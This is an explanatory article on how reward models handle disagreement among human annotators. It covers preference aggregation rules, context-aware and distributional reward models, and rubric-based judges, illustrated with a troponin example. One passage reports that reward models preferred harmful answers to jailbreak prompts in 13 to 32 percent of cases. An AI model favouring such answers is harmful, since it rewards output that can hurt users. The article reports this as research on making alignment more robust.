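# Context-aware reward models: judging answers from a stated user perspective

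## Why do people disagree about which of two answers is better?

A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, first learns to continue text and then goes through further training in which human judgements shape how it answers. People can't grade every answer produced during this training, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and use them to train a second program, called the reward model. The reward model gives an answer to a prompt a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. Training then uses this score in place of human judgements. The score can represent people's preferences only to the extent that they agree, and they disagree on a large share of questions.

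### From two answers to a trained model

Human judgements are usually collected as preference pairs. An annotator, typically a paid worker, reads two answers to the same prompt and labels the one they prefer. Suppose the prompt is "What does a raised troponin level mean?" Troponin is a protein that leaks out of injured heart muscle. Answer A lists the conditions that can raise it and explains how a clinician reads a series of measurements. Answer B explains in plain terms that the heart muscle may be injured and urges the reader to get medical help.

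*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three stages. Annotators compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then tune the language model to maximize the predicted reward.

The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

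p = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 in 100 people would pick A. Scores of 7.0 and 6.0 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the gap. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 3 means 95 in 100 would pick A. Training lowers −log p for each pair, where p is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Here this penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so an unexpected label changes the scores more than an expected one.

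The language model that developers train with these scores is called the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers can also skip this training, sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Either way, scores of 2.0 and 1.0 favor the clinical answer, whether the user is a cardiologist or a frightened patient. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that the method works well when everyone would agree that one answer is better, since the annotator's choice then probably matches what any later user would choose.

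### How often annotators agree

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites older work in which annotators agreed on only about 65% of two-way choices, where chance would give 50%. Newer measurements fall both above and below 65%. Annotators for *TaP* (2025), who could also declare a tie, agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) re-examined MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs, and found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. A tie counted as a separate verdict, which makes agreement harder to reach than in a two-way choice. The rate of agreement depends on the task and on the options annotators are given.

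Some of the disagreement comes from people changing their own judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and a second verdict of "about the same" counted as a mismatch. Still, these people knew their own situation, so missing information about the user cannot explain why their judgments changed. Even a very full description of the user therefore seems unlikely to raise agreement to 100%.

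Datasets built for training often have much higher agreement, partly because their creators filter out disagreement. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 preference dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five judgements per pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3. They kept the three that agreed best and discarded the pair if even those lay more than two points apart. They report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, which they attribute partly to this filtering and partly to strict recruitment and quality control. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily.) Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, computed the same statistic on the unfiltered judgements behind an earlier NVIDIA dataset, HelpSteer2, and got 0.389. Annotators answered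 different questions for the two datasets, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

### What the disagreements are about

Discarding contested pairs makes sense if the disagreement is noise. Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, whose annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge, or a little over 30% of the two combined. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

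The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | Example from the datasets | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one answer describes a server, the other acts as one | 20% | 22% |
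| Verbosity | Gold or silver necklace as a gift: 356 words against 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot: a numbered list against headings | 20% | 32% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, for someone who had overheard the term | 10% | 10% |
| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Safety | Physical discipline of a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | A garbled equation that one answer declines to solve | 4% | 4% |
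| Complying against refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| One refusal against another | A loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A wrong algorithm in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Errors account for a minority of disagreements. Zhang and colleagues estimate that over 75% are influenced by factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts. The researchers assigned these causes by interpreting the pairs themselves, and when three of them independently labelled 50 new examples from each dataset, they agreed moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). The broad ordering of causes is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

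Annotators can disagree about the troponin question for different reasons. If answer A names the wrong organ and one annotator misses the error, closer checking settles the dispute, whoever the reader is. But both answers may be correct, and the annotators may disagree because one pictures a junior doctor and the other a patient with a hospital letter. Pitis and colleagues formally describe this second case as one in which a user's prompt expresses only part of their intent and the annotator has to infer the rest. Two annotators with identical tastes can then choose different answers because they inferred different intents.

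People who agree on who is asking and why can still disagree because their tastes and values differ. Of two patients with the same letter, one may want a three-sentence answer and the other three pages. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss": some users would welcome a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. Their survey of 15,000 people in five countries found a wide spread of such preferences within every country. Their work also suggests that ordinary datasets understate this spread, because an annotator who must choose between two secular condolences can't record a religious preference. When they sampled four answers at a time from each of 21 language models, the average model produced a traditional answer in only 15% of the sets on one of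 the two value dimensions they tracked.

Disagreement that remains after removing errors may not reflect real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer without holding any view, or form a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention. They add that annotators may read "helpful" differently, as informative, emotionally supportive or practical, and so disagree about the question rather than the answers. In an analysis of two datasets, leaving out the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The three-day repetition test also suggests that some answers are unstable. Some of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues count as diverging must come from people who would have answered differently on another day, but how many cannot be determined from their data.

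Who does the judging also matters, though it is hard to tell how much. Jha took the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Independent mistakes by the four annotators would also produce some such splits, so the figure is weak evidence that the two groups want different things. It is better evidence that when two annotators agree on a winner, another two may still choose the other answer.

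### What reward models do with contested pairs

Standard practice is to reduce several annotators' labels to the majority choice before training, which makes a 3–1 vote look the same as a 4–0 vote. Zhang and colleagues trained some Bradley-Terry reward models on these majority labels and others on every individual label, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. On 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, the gap between the two answers' scores was similar whether annotators agreed or split. Ideally, the gap would be wide where they agree and narrow where they split.

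One statistic measures how often a randomly chosen, strongly diverging pair has a narrower gap than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, and training on every label changed little (0.438 and 0.489). Values under 0.5 mean that the gap was, if anything, slightly wider where people disagreed. Two larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, also scored below 0.5 on MultiPref (0.494 and 0.400).

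Padmakumar and colleagues found a related weakness in a smaller study. Three annotators estimated how ten people would split on each of 150 pairs of answers. The correlation between these estimates and a reward model's predictions was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several.

LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to score or compare answers, behaved similarly in tests by Zhang and colleagues. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of high-agreement pairs. On HelpSteer2, it did so somewhat less often for diverging pairs (57.3%) than for high-agreement pairs (64.6%). When annotators split over a pair in which one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the judge picked the complying answer 68% of the time.

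All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may do better, but model quality is only part of the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. These did detect contested pairs better than chance, with values between 0.58 and 0.65 for the best versions, which is useful for setting such pairs aside. But a wide spread on the troponin answers shows only that readers differ, and the policy still has to answer a particular reader.

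### Judgements that further information can reverse

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished between basic and non-basic value judgements, and Pitis and colleagues build on this distinction. A judgement is basic if the person who makes it means it to hold in every conceivable circumstance, and non-basic if some further fact could overturn it. "Answer A is better than answer B" is non-basic, while "An answer that names the wrong organ is worse than one that names the right organ" is close to basic.

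Adding one sentence to a prompt can change which answer people prefer. If the prompt begins "I am the cardiologist on call", most people would choose the clinical answer. If it begins "This was in a letter from the hospital and I don't understand it", most would choose the plain one. Two annotators who disagreed over the question alone may each have been right about a different reader. Pitis and colleagues also describe a technical question whose best answer depends on the user's education, and a question of etiquette whose best answer depends on where the user lives. They suggest that many preference queries, perhaps most, ask for a non-basic judgement, though this is an estimate, not a count. The taxonomy gives the estimate some support, because the right length and complexity of an answer often depend on who is reading.

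Such a sentence is called a context, which is text added to the prompt that specifies for whom, in what situation or by what standard the judge should compare the answers. A stated perspective is a context that describes the user's own situation, values or tastes, such as "I am the cardiologist on call." The context "judge only whether the facts are correct" does not include a stated perspective. A preference reversal occurs when one context makes the first answer better and another makes the second better. Researchers have built datasets of such cases.

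A context-aware reward model is a reward model whose score depends on the context as well as on the prompt and the answer. If x is the prompt, z the context and y₁ and y₂ the two answers, the Bradley-Terry formula keeps its shape:

p = σ(r(x, z, y₁) − r(x, z, y₂)).

For the cardiologist, answer A might score 2.0 and answer B 1.0, which gives A a probability of 0.73, as before. For the patient, A might score 0.5 and B 2.5, which lowers A's probability to 0.12. An ordinary reward model, given only the question about troponin, has to return the same scores for both people.

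## What does a single score do with disagreement, and what does a stated context change?

When clinicians and patients both label the troponin answers, training an ordinary reward model merges their preferences by a definite rule, even if the developers never chose one. A context-aware reward model can keep the two groups' preferences separate, but developers who need one answer for everyone then have to decide explicitly how much weight to give each group's preferences.

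### Hidden context and the Borda rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model does not receive. The annotator's occupation is hidden context in the troponin example, and labelling instructions can be too. For half of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators picked the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. A model trained on both halves is not told which criterion the annotator used.

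Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the probability that people prefer it to another candidate answer drawn at random.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey, give a short proof. Training adjusts the score r(y) of each answer y until no small change would lower the average penalty. At that point,

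Borda(y) = the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the candidate answers z.

The average win rate that the model predicts for y therefore equals its average win rate in the data. Since the predicted win rate rises with r(y), an answer with a higher Borda score also has a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score, but real reward models score all answers with one shared set of parameters. The survey cites a proof that, for a simple class of such models, training can rank a pair of answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on how to rank them.

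The Borda rule rewards broad acceptability. Suppose a question about troponin has four answers: a clinical answer A, a plain answer B, an answer C that combines the two, and D, a weaker version of C. Clinicians make up 60% of readers and rank them A, C, D, B. Patients make up the other 40% and rank them B, C, D, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, yet C has the higher Borda score (0.67 against 0.60) because everyone ranks it second. Without D, A wins by 0.60 to 0.50, although nobody has changed their mind about A or C. This matters because language models often produce many near-copies of an answer, and adding one can change which answer wins.

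If developers first reduce the labels to majority choices, training instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Answer A then comes first with or without D. This routine step in preparing the data can thus change which answer the policy learns to give.

### What the pooled labels leave out

With only two answers, the Borda rule picks the one that people choose more often. Suppose that answer A is worth 3 points more than B to the clinicians and 6 points less to the patients. If choices within each group follow the Bradley-Terry formula, about 95.3% of clinicians and 0.2% of patients choose A. The pooled probability is

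0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.002 ≈ 0.57.

A single reward model reproduces this figure with a score gap of about +0.29 and favors A. Utility, meaning how much an answer is worth to the person who reads it, favors B on average:

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−6) = −0.6.

A reward model that receives the reader's group as context can give a gap of +3 for clinicians and −6 for patients, and it predicts individual choices far better than a model that gives both groups the same gap. The average training penalty, −log p, is 0.12 with the two separate gaps and 0.68 with the single gap, barely below the 0.69 of a coin toss. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *MiCRo*. When groups in a population have different preferences, the loss of a single Bradley-Terry model has a lower bound that no amount of data or model capacity can remove, and this bound rises as the groups' choice probabilities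 move apart.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm through the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. The researchers add that giving more weight to intense preferences is also risky, since a small group with extreme views could then dominate.

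Changing the training formula can't fully solve this problem, because the pooled labels lack the necessary information. A second population, in which A is worth 0.29 points more than B to everyone, would also choose A 57% of the time, but its average utility would favor A. The two datasets would look identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility. They also found that the learned ranking is correct when hidden context adds independent variation of the same kind to every answer's value. Preference reversals don't meet that condition, because one hidden fact raises one answer's value and lowers the other's.

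Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much utility can be lost this way. They place all utilities between 0 and 1 and use a number β for how reliably people choose the answer they value more. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers. The troponin example fits this scheme with β = 6 if clinicians value A 0.5 more than B and patients value B 1 more than A. If each group's worse answer is worth 0 to it, the average utility is 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so choosing A gives a distortion of 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33.

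The worst cases are more serious. When each user contributes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 in some population, or 3 when β = 6. For standard reward-model training, the worst case is roughly β or more when β is large. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β if the policy must also stay close to the original language model, as developers usually require. A typical loss may be much smaller.

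More information about each person can help even without a stated context. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preference types under certain structural assumptions. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines how many repeated comparisons per user and task are needed to rank models by average utility.

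### Intents, prompts and contexts

Pitis and colleagues turn their idea that a prompt expresses only part of the user's intent into a formal model. This "intent-utility formalism" has a set of intents, a set of prompts, a set of answers and a utility function u(i, y), which gives the value of answer y to someone with intent i. A person with that intent prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

p = σ(u(i, y₁) − u(i, y₂)).

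People can write the same prompt x with many different intents, and a context z narrows the possibilities. Formally, contexts divide all intents into separate groups, such as "asked by a clinician" and "asked by a patient", and p(z | x) is the share of people writing prompt x whose intent falls in group z.

The utility of an answer to the prompt alone is then a weighted average over contexts:

u(x, y) = Σ p(z | x) u((x, z), y), summed over z.

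Let Δ_z be the difference in utility between two answers in context z, and Δ the difference given only the prompt. The same averaging gives Δ = Σ p(z | x) Δ_z, which is −0.6 in the troponin example. Defining Δ this way is a choice about what the reward model should aim for. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that standard training doesn't compute expected utility, but they argue that an ideal annotator would use it because it satisfies attractive axioms of rational choice.

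### Splitting the error into two parts

A two-step system estimates the probability of each context, p̂(z | x), and how much better one answer is in that context, Δ̂_z. Its overall estimate is the weighted sum Δ̂ = Σ p̂(z | x) Δ̂_z. An ordinary reward model never learns these weights, so the analysis applies to a system that calculates them explicitly.

With p and p̂ as shorthand for the true and estimated weights, the error is

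Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p Δ_z − Σ p̂ Δ̂_z.

Adding and subtracting Σ p Δ̂_z leaves the value unchanged and lets the terms regroup:

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p (Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ Δ̂_z (p − p̂).

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, which gives the bound:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p − p̂|.

Pitis and colleagues call Σ p |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| the context-weighted prediction error, which measures how badly the system judges the answers when it has the right context. They call Σ |Δ̂_z| |p − p̂| the preference-weighted inference error, which measures how badly the system estimates who is asking. Mistakes in that estimate count more in contexts where the choice of answer matters more.

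Suppose the system overestimates the share of clinicians and slightly underestimates how strongly both groups feel:

| | Clinicians | Patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Estimated weight | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| True difference, A minus B | 3 | −6 | −0.6 (weighted) |
| Estimated difference, A minus B | 2 | −5 | +0.6 (weighted) |
| Prediction error | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 1.0 |
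| Inference error | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 | 1.4 |

The actual error is the distance between −0.6 and +0.6, or 1.2. The bound is 1.0 + 1.4 = 2.4, twice the actual error, because some of the individual mistakes cancel out.

The same reasoning is simpler for one user with one definite context. If a patient asks and the system assumes the user is a clinician, it estimates a difference of +2 when the true difference is −6, an error of 8. Misjudging the patient's preference (−5 instead of −6) accounts for 1 of that error, and using the wrong context (+2 instead of −5) accounts for the other 7. If the patient states their situation and the model takes it into account, only the error of 1 remains.

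### From no context to a context that gives the answer away

How the error divides depends on how detailed the contexts are. With no context, there is nothing to infer, so all of the error comes from predicting preferences from the prompt. At the opposite extreme, the context could be "The preferred response is B." Predicting the preference is then trivial, but inferring the context is as hard as finding the best answer.

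Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. More specific contexts should make preferences easier to predict but be harder to infer. The most useful contexts would fall in between, especially if one context, such as "I have no medical training", settles many comparisons. They also suspect that a prompt has fewer plausible contexts than plausible answers. If so, paying annotators to supply contexts along with preferences could make better use of their time than paying them for preferences alone.

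Their experiments partly support this trade-off. Models predicted preferences better from specific criteria than from scenarios, and better from scenarios than from a user profile that applied to every prompt. This ordering concerns only the prediction error. Testing the full trade-off would also require measuring how the inference error grows as contexts become more specific, using the same prompts and answers throughout.

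### What the bound does not establish

The bound relies on the triangle inequality, so it holds for any division of users into groups, including useless ones such as grouping them by the day of the week they write. It doesn't show that separating contexts reduces the error. In the troponin example, the true gap is −0.6. The single reward model's gap of +0.29 is off by 0.89, while the two-step system in the table is off by 1.2.

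Improving one step can increase the total error. If the system learned the exact differences of 3 and −6 but kept its mistaken weights, its estimate would be +1.2. The error would grow from 1.2 to 1.8, even though the bound would fall from 2.4 to 1.8. If it instead kept the imperfect differences and learned the correct weights, its estimate would be −0.8 and it would correctly choose B. Better judgement within each context is therefore not enough when the system has to guess who is asking, and users can remove much of that guesswork by stating their context.

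The calculation also assumes that a point of utility means the same for clinicians and patients. Bradley-Terry training infers the size of a difference in utility from how consistently people choose, but a group can choose consistently without caring much. Patients might almost always prefer plain language and still lose little by reading the clinical answer. Gölz and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a common scale from 0 to 1 and the same β for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that people always choose the answer they value more. In that case, 60% would choose A, and the labels would not show how much anyone gained or lost, even if each label came with the annotator's group.

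Large differences are hard to estimate even if the common scale is right. A difference of −6 means that about 25 in 10,000 patients choose A, and a difference of −5 means that about 67 in 10,000 do. A few mistaken clicks could make these two cases hard to tell apart, even though the difference between them affects the average utility.

Finally, the bound takes the weights p(z | x) as given. They could represent the annotators, the current users or the people the developers want to serve. For the college chatbot, these choices could lead to different answers about the Pell Grant, and measuring the weights more accurately wouldn't show which population to use. Stating a context also leaves some disagreement unresolved. Patients, for example, disagree about how long an answer should be, so Bradley-Terry training on their labels still merges their preferences by the Borda rule.

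### Methods that leave the context implicit

Explicit contexts require someone to know what separates the users and to record or infer it. Several methods work without that information.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible utilities for each answer. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b is

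Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ converts its input into a probability by means of the normal distribution. A large s indicates that an answer's value depends on something missing from the data. The researchers also calculate r², the share of the variation in utility that the answers themselves explain. On HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The method thus detected the mixture of instructions without receiving any record of it.

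They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined labels preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of cases. A distributional model did so in 32.1% of cases when they ranked answers by average utility, and in 13.4% when they ranked them by the low end of the predicted range. With the second ranking, helpfulness accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The lower rate came from treating contested answers cautiously, which is useful when one possible reading of an answer is dangerous. For the troponin question, however, the same caution could favor a compromise over the answer that best suits a particular reader. Pitis and colleagues raise a similar objection, that a distributional model leaves preference reversals unresolved.

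A simpler approach keeps one score per answer but trains the model to be less certain about contested pairs. Developers can use soft labels, such as 0.75 for a vote of 3 to 1, if several people judged each pair. Padmakumar and colleagues created a substitute for datasets with only one judgement per pair. They had Llama-3 70B Instruct judge each pair ten times with some randomness, and they turned the results into a margin m:

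m = |votes for one answer − 5| / 5.

When the simulated judges split 5 to 5, m is 0. A split of 8 to 2 gives 0.6, and a unanimous result gives 1. The training penalty is calculated from the score gap minus m. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if m = 0 and 0.69 if m = 1, so the model has to separate the scores further where the judges agree.

On their 150 test pairs, this reward regularization raised the correlation with estimated human preferences from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and left it almost unchanged for prompts with one. The gain was larger on the two datasets the model had not trained on (0.38 to 0.49), but on three of the six datasets the correlation fell slightly or stayed the same. The samples are small, and the researchers caution that simulated judges may misrepresent real groups. The method's advantage is that developers can apply it to an old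 dataset without knowing anything about the users. It makes the single score a better estimate of how people split, but the score is still the same for every reader.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of them. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the combined weight of the models that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If clinicians and patients always choose their own group's favorite of the two troponin answers, a set that gives weight 0.6 to a model scoring A higher and 0.4 to a model scoring B higher would be perfectly calibrated.

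They proved that the number of models needed for an average squared error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε, and that developers can remove models with extreme preferences without losing much accuracy. On four datasets, sets of two to four models came closer to the observed splits than any single model that always names one winner. That baseline is weak, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model outputs a probability and can also express a 60–40 split. The stronger argument for a set of models is that developers can train a separate policy on each one. A chatbot could then show several answers or vary its answers in proportion to the population, whereas a policy trained on one score tends to repeat the winning kind of answer.

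This method needs the vote shares but not the annotators' identities or a description of their groups. It can't recover the real groups, because many different mixtures of people would produce the same vote shares. It also gives no guarantee about which answer people like most when there are three or more.

Shen and colleagues combine implicit and explicit context. Their system, MiCRo, first learns several reward functions from ordinary preference labels, without a description of the groups that gave the labels. It then uses fewer examples, with stated contexts, to learn how much weight to give each function in each context. This reduces the need for labelled contexts, but the system can only combine preferences that its original reward functions captured.

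### Combining preferences after separating them

A chatbot with one known user can use that user's context. Developers still have to combine preferences when the context is unknown or when one decision applies to many people, such as whether to remove a comment from a forum. Once they have separate estimates for each group, they can choose how to combine them.

Expected utility multiplies each group's gain or loss by the group's weight and adds the results. In the troponin example, A wins under this rule only if clinicians make up more than 67% of readers. If the developers instead count predicted choices, which is the Borda rule for two answers, A wins once clinicians make up more than about 52%. When the share of clinicians is between those percentages, the two rules select different answers from the same estimates.

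Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) make the choice of group weights explicit in *Jury Learning*. They argue that a decision-maker needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many people disagree. Their system learns to predict the judgement of each annotator in a dataset. The person deploying it then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws juries of annotators who fit this description, predicts their ratings, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

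Gordon and colleagues had 18 moderators of online communities design juries for judging whether comments were toxic. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries that mirrored the dataset. The moderators' juries reached different verdicts from the standard approach on 14% of comments. The choice of jury therefore has practical consequences, but this difference doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Juries are also limited to the kinds of people who labelled the original data.

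Other rules give more weight to equality. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both have an average utility of 2. Nash welfare multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, so it favors the equal answer. For two people, the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3. One anonymous comparison per person isn't enough to apply this rule, because a population that is indifferent between two answers and a population split evenly between strong opposing preferences both produce a 50–50 vote. Separate estimates for each group can distinguish the two populations if the contexts separate the opposing groups and the utilities are comparable.

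## How does a reward model take a stated perspective into account?

Most context-aware reward models read information about the user as text, alongside the prompt and the answer, so they need no special input for it. They differ in how they turn this text into a score and in how developers train them to use the context.

### From text to a score

The most common kind of reward model is a language model with a different last step. A language model converts its input into a long list of numbers, the embedding, and uses it to predict the next word. A scalar reward model uses the embedding to calculate a single score. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, write the calculation as

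r(x, y) = v · e(x, y),

where e(x, y) is the embedding of the prompt and the answer, and v is a list of weights. The dot stands for multiplying each number in the embedding by its weight and adding up the results. A context-aware model replaces e(x, y) with e(x, z, y). The weights stay the same for every reader, so the cardiologist and the patient get different scores only because their contexts produce different embeddings.

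Pitis and colleagues' model takes an input that opens with an instruction to continue a conversation in the way that a reasonable evaluator would score highest, given the criteria or context that follows. The context, the conversation and the finished answer come next. The model outputs only one number. Models of this type process text from left to right, so a context placed before the answer can affect how the model encodes every word of the answer.

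The model scores each answer separately. To compare the two troponin answers for both readers, developers run it four times, once for each combination of answer and context.

### One question with a criterion, a scenario and a profile

Pitis and colleagues trained and tested their model on the reasonable preference reversal (RPR) datasets, which they generated with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo. Every prompt comes with two answers and two contexts, each context favoring a different answer. In one example, the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Answer A covers vitamins, flavor and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. Answer B covers sales, customers and supply chains.

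| Form of context | Favors answer A | Favors answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Includes verified nutritional facts and historical data | Considers the economic impact on the food industry |
| Scenario | A high school student is writing about a food controversy for a nutrition class | A high school student is preparing for a business competition on how a controversial product affects its industry |
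| Profile | The user likes detailed, scientifically sound explanations and the cultural side of a topic | The user likes practical, economically feasible ideas and dislikes overly technical answers |

The last row condenses two of the five user profiles that Pitis and colleagues used. Their data does not label how these profiles match the two answers, so the match shown here is a plausible interpretation.

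A criterion states what to look for in the answer. With a scenario, the model has to work out what would help in that situation, although here the full scenario for answer A also mentions nutritional information and history, which leaves little to work out. The profiles don't mention pizza, so the model has to apply a general preference to a specific pair of answers. But one profile can accompany every prompt a user writes, while a criterion or scenario usually fits only one.

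A reward model can use a context only to rank the answers it is given. Both pizza answers are a single paragraph, so they would tie on a criterion about following the requested format.

### Scores from a judge's rating

Developers can also use an ordinary chat model as an LLM judge without training it. Pitis and colleagues did this with several versions of Llama 3. For criteria, their prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 7 that reflects only the stated criterion and ignores overall quality. The researchers then start the judge's reply themselves, up to the place where the number belongs, and look up the probability that the model gives to each rating. The score is the average rating, weighted by these probabilities:

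score = Σ k · p(k), summed over the ratings k = 1 to 7.

Suppose the judge receives the patient's context. For answer A, it assigns a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 4, 0.6 to a 5 and 0.2 to a 6, which gives a weighted score of 5.0. For answer B, it assigns 0.6 to a 5 and 0.4 to a 6, which gives 5.4. The most likely rating is 5 for both answers, but B has the higher weighted score.

Because these probabilities were not available for GPT-4 Turbo, Pitis and colleagues had it state a single rating from 1 to 10 for each answer and broke ties at random. A tie has an even chance of counting as an error, so some of the difference between GPT-4 Turbo and other judges may come from the scoring method rather than from how well each judge handles context.

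Nobody has fitted the weighted rating to people's choices, so a difference of 0.4 ranks the answers but doesn't give a Bradley-Terry probability that a person would prefer B.

### Judges that reason before they choose

A generative judge writes an assessment before it gives a verdict. Pitis and colleagues tested one, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2. It receives the prompt, both answers and a rubric, then writes feedback and ends with "A" or "B". Its developers trained it on 300,000 examples, generated with GPT-4's help, that included stated criteria.

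A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y),

where s is the answer's score on criterion c_k and w_k is that criterion's weight. Suppose answer A scores 2 for plain language and 5 for completeness, and answer B scores 5 and 2. With a patient's weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A gets 2.6 and B gets 4.4. With a clinician's weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the totals switch places. The preference reverses even though the judge's opinion of each answer on each criterion stays the same. Anything missing from the list, such as whether the answer urges the patient to get help, has no effect on the total.

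Many generative judges write a comparison based on the criteria and then choose an answer, rather than mechanically adding up a rubric. Developers therefore need a training method that works on text. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge trained in two stages. The judge first learned to imitate assessments by stronger models, with about 8,700 examples for the versions built on ordinary chat models. It then compared pairs of answers and received a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the label and −1 when it didn't.

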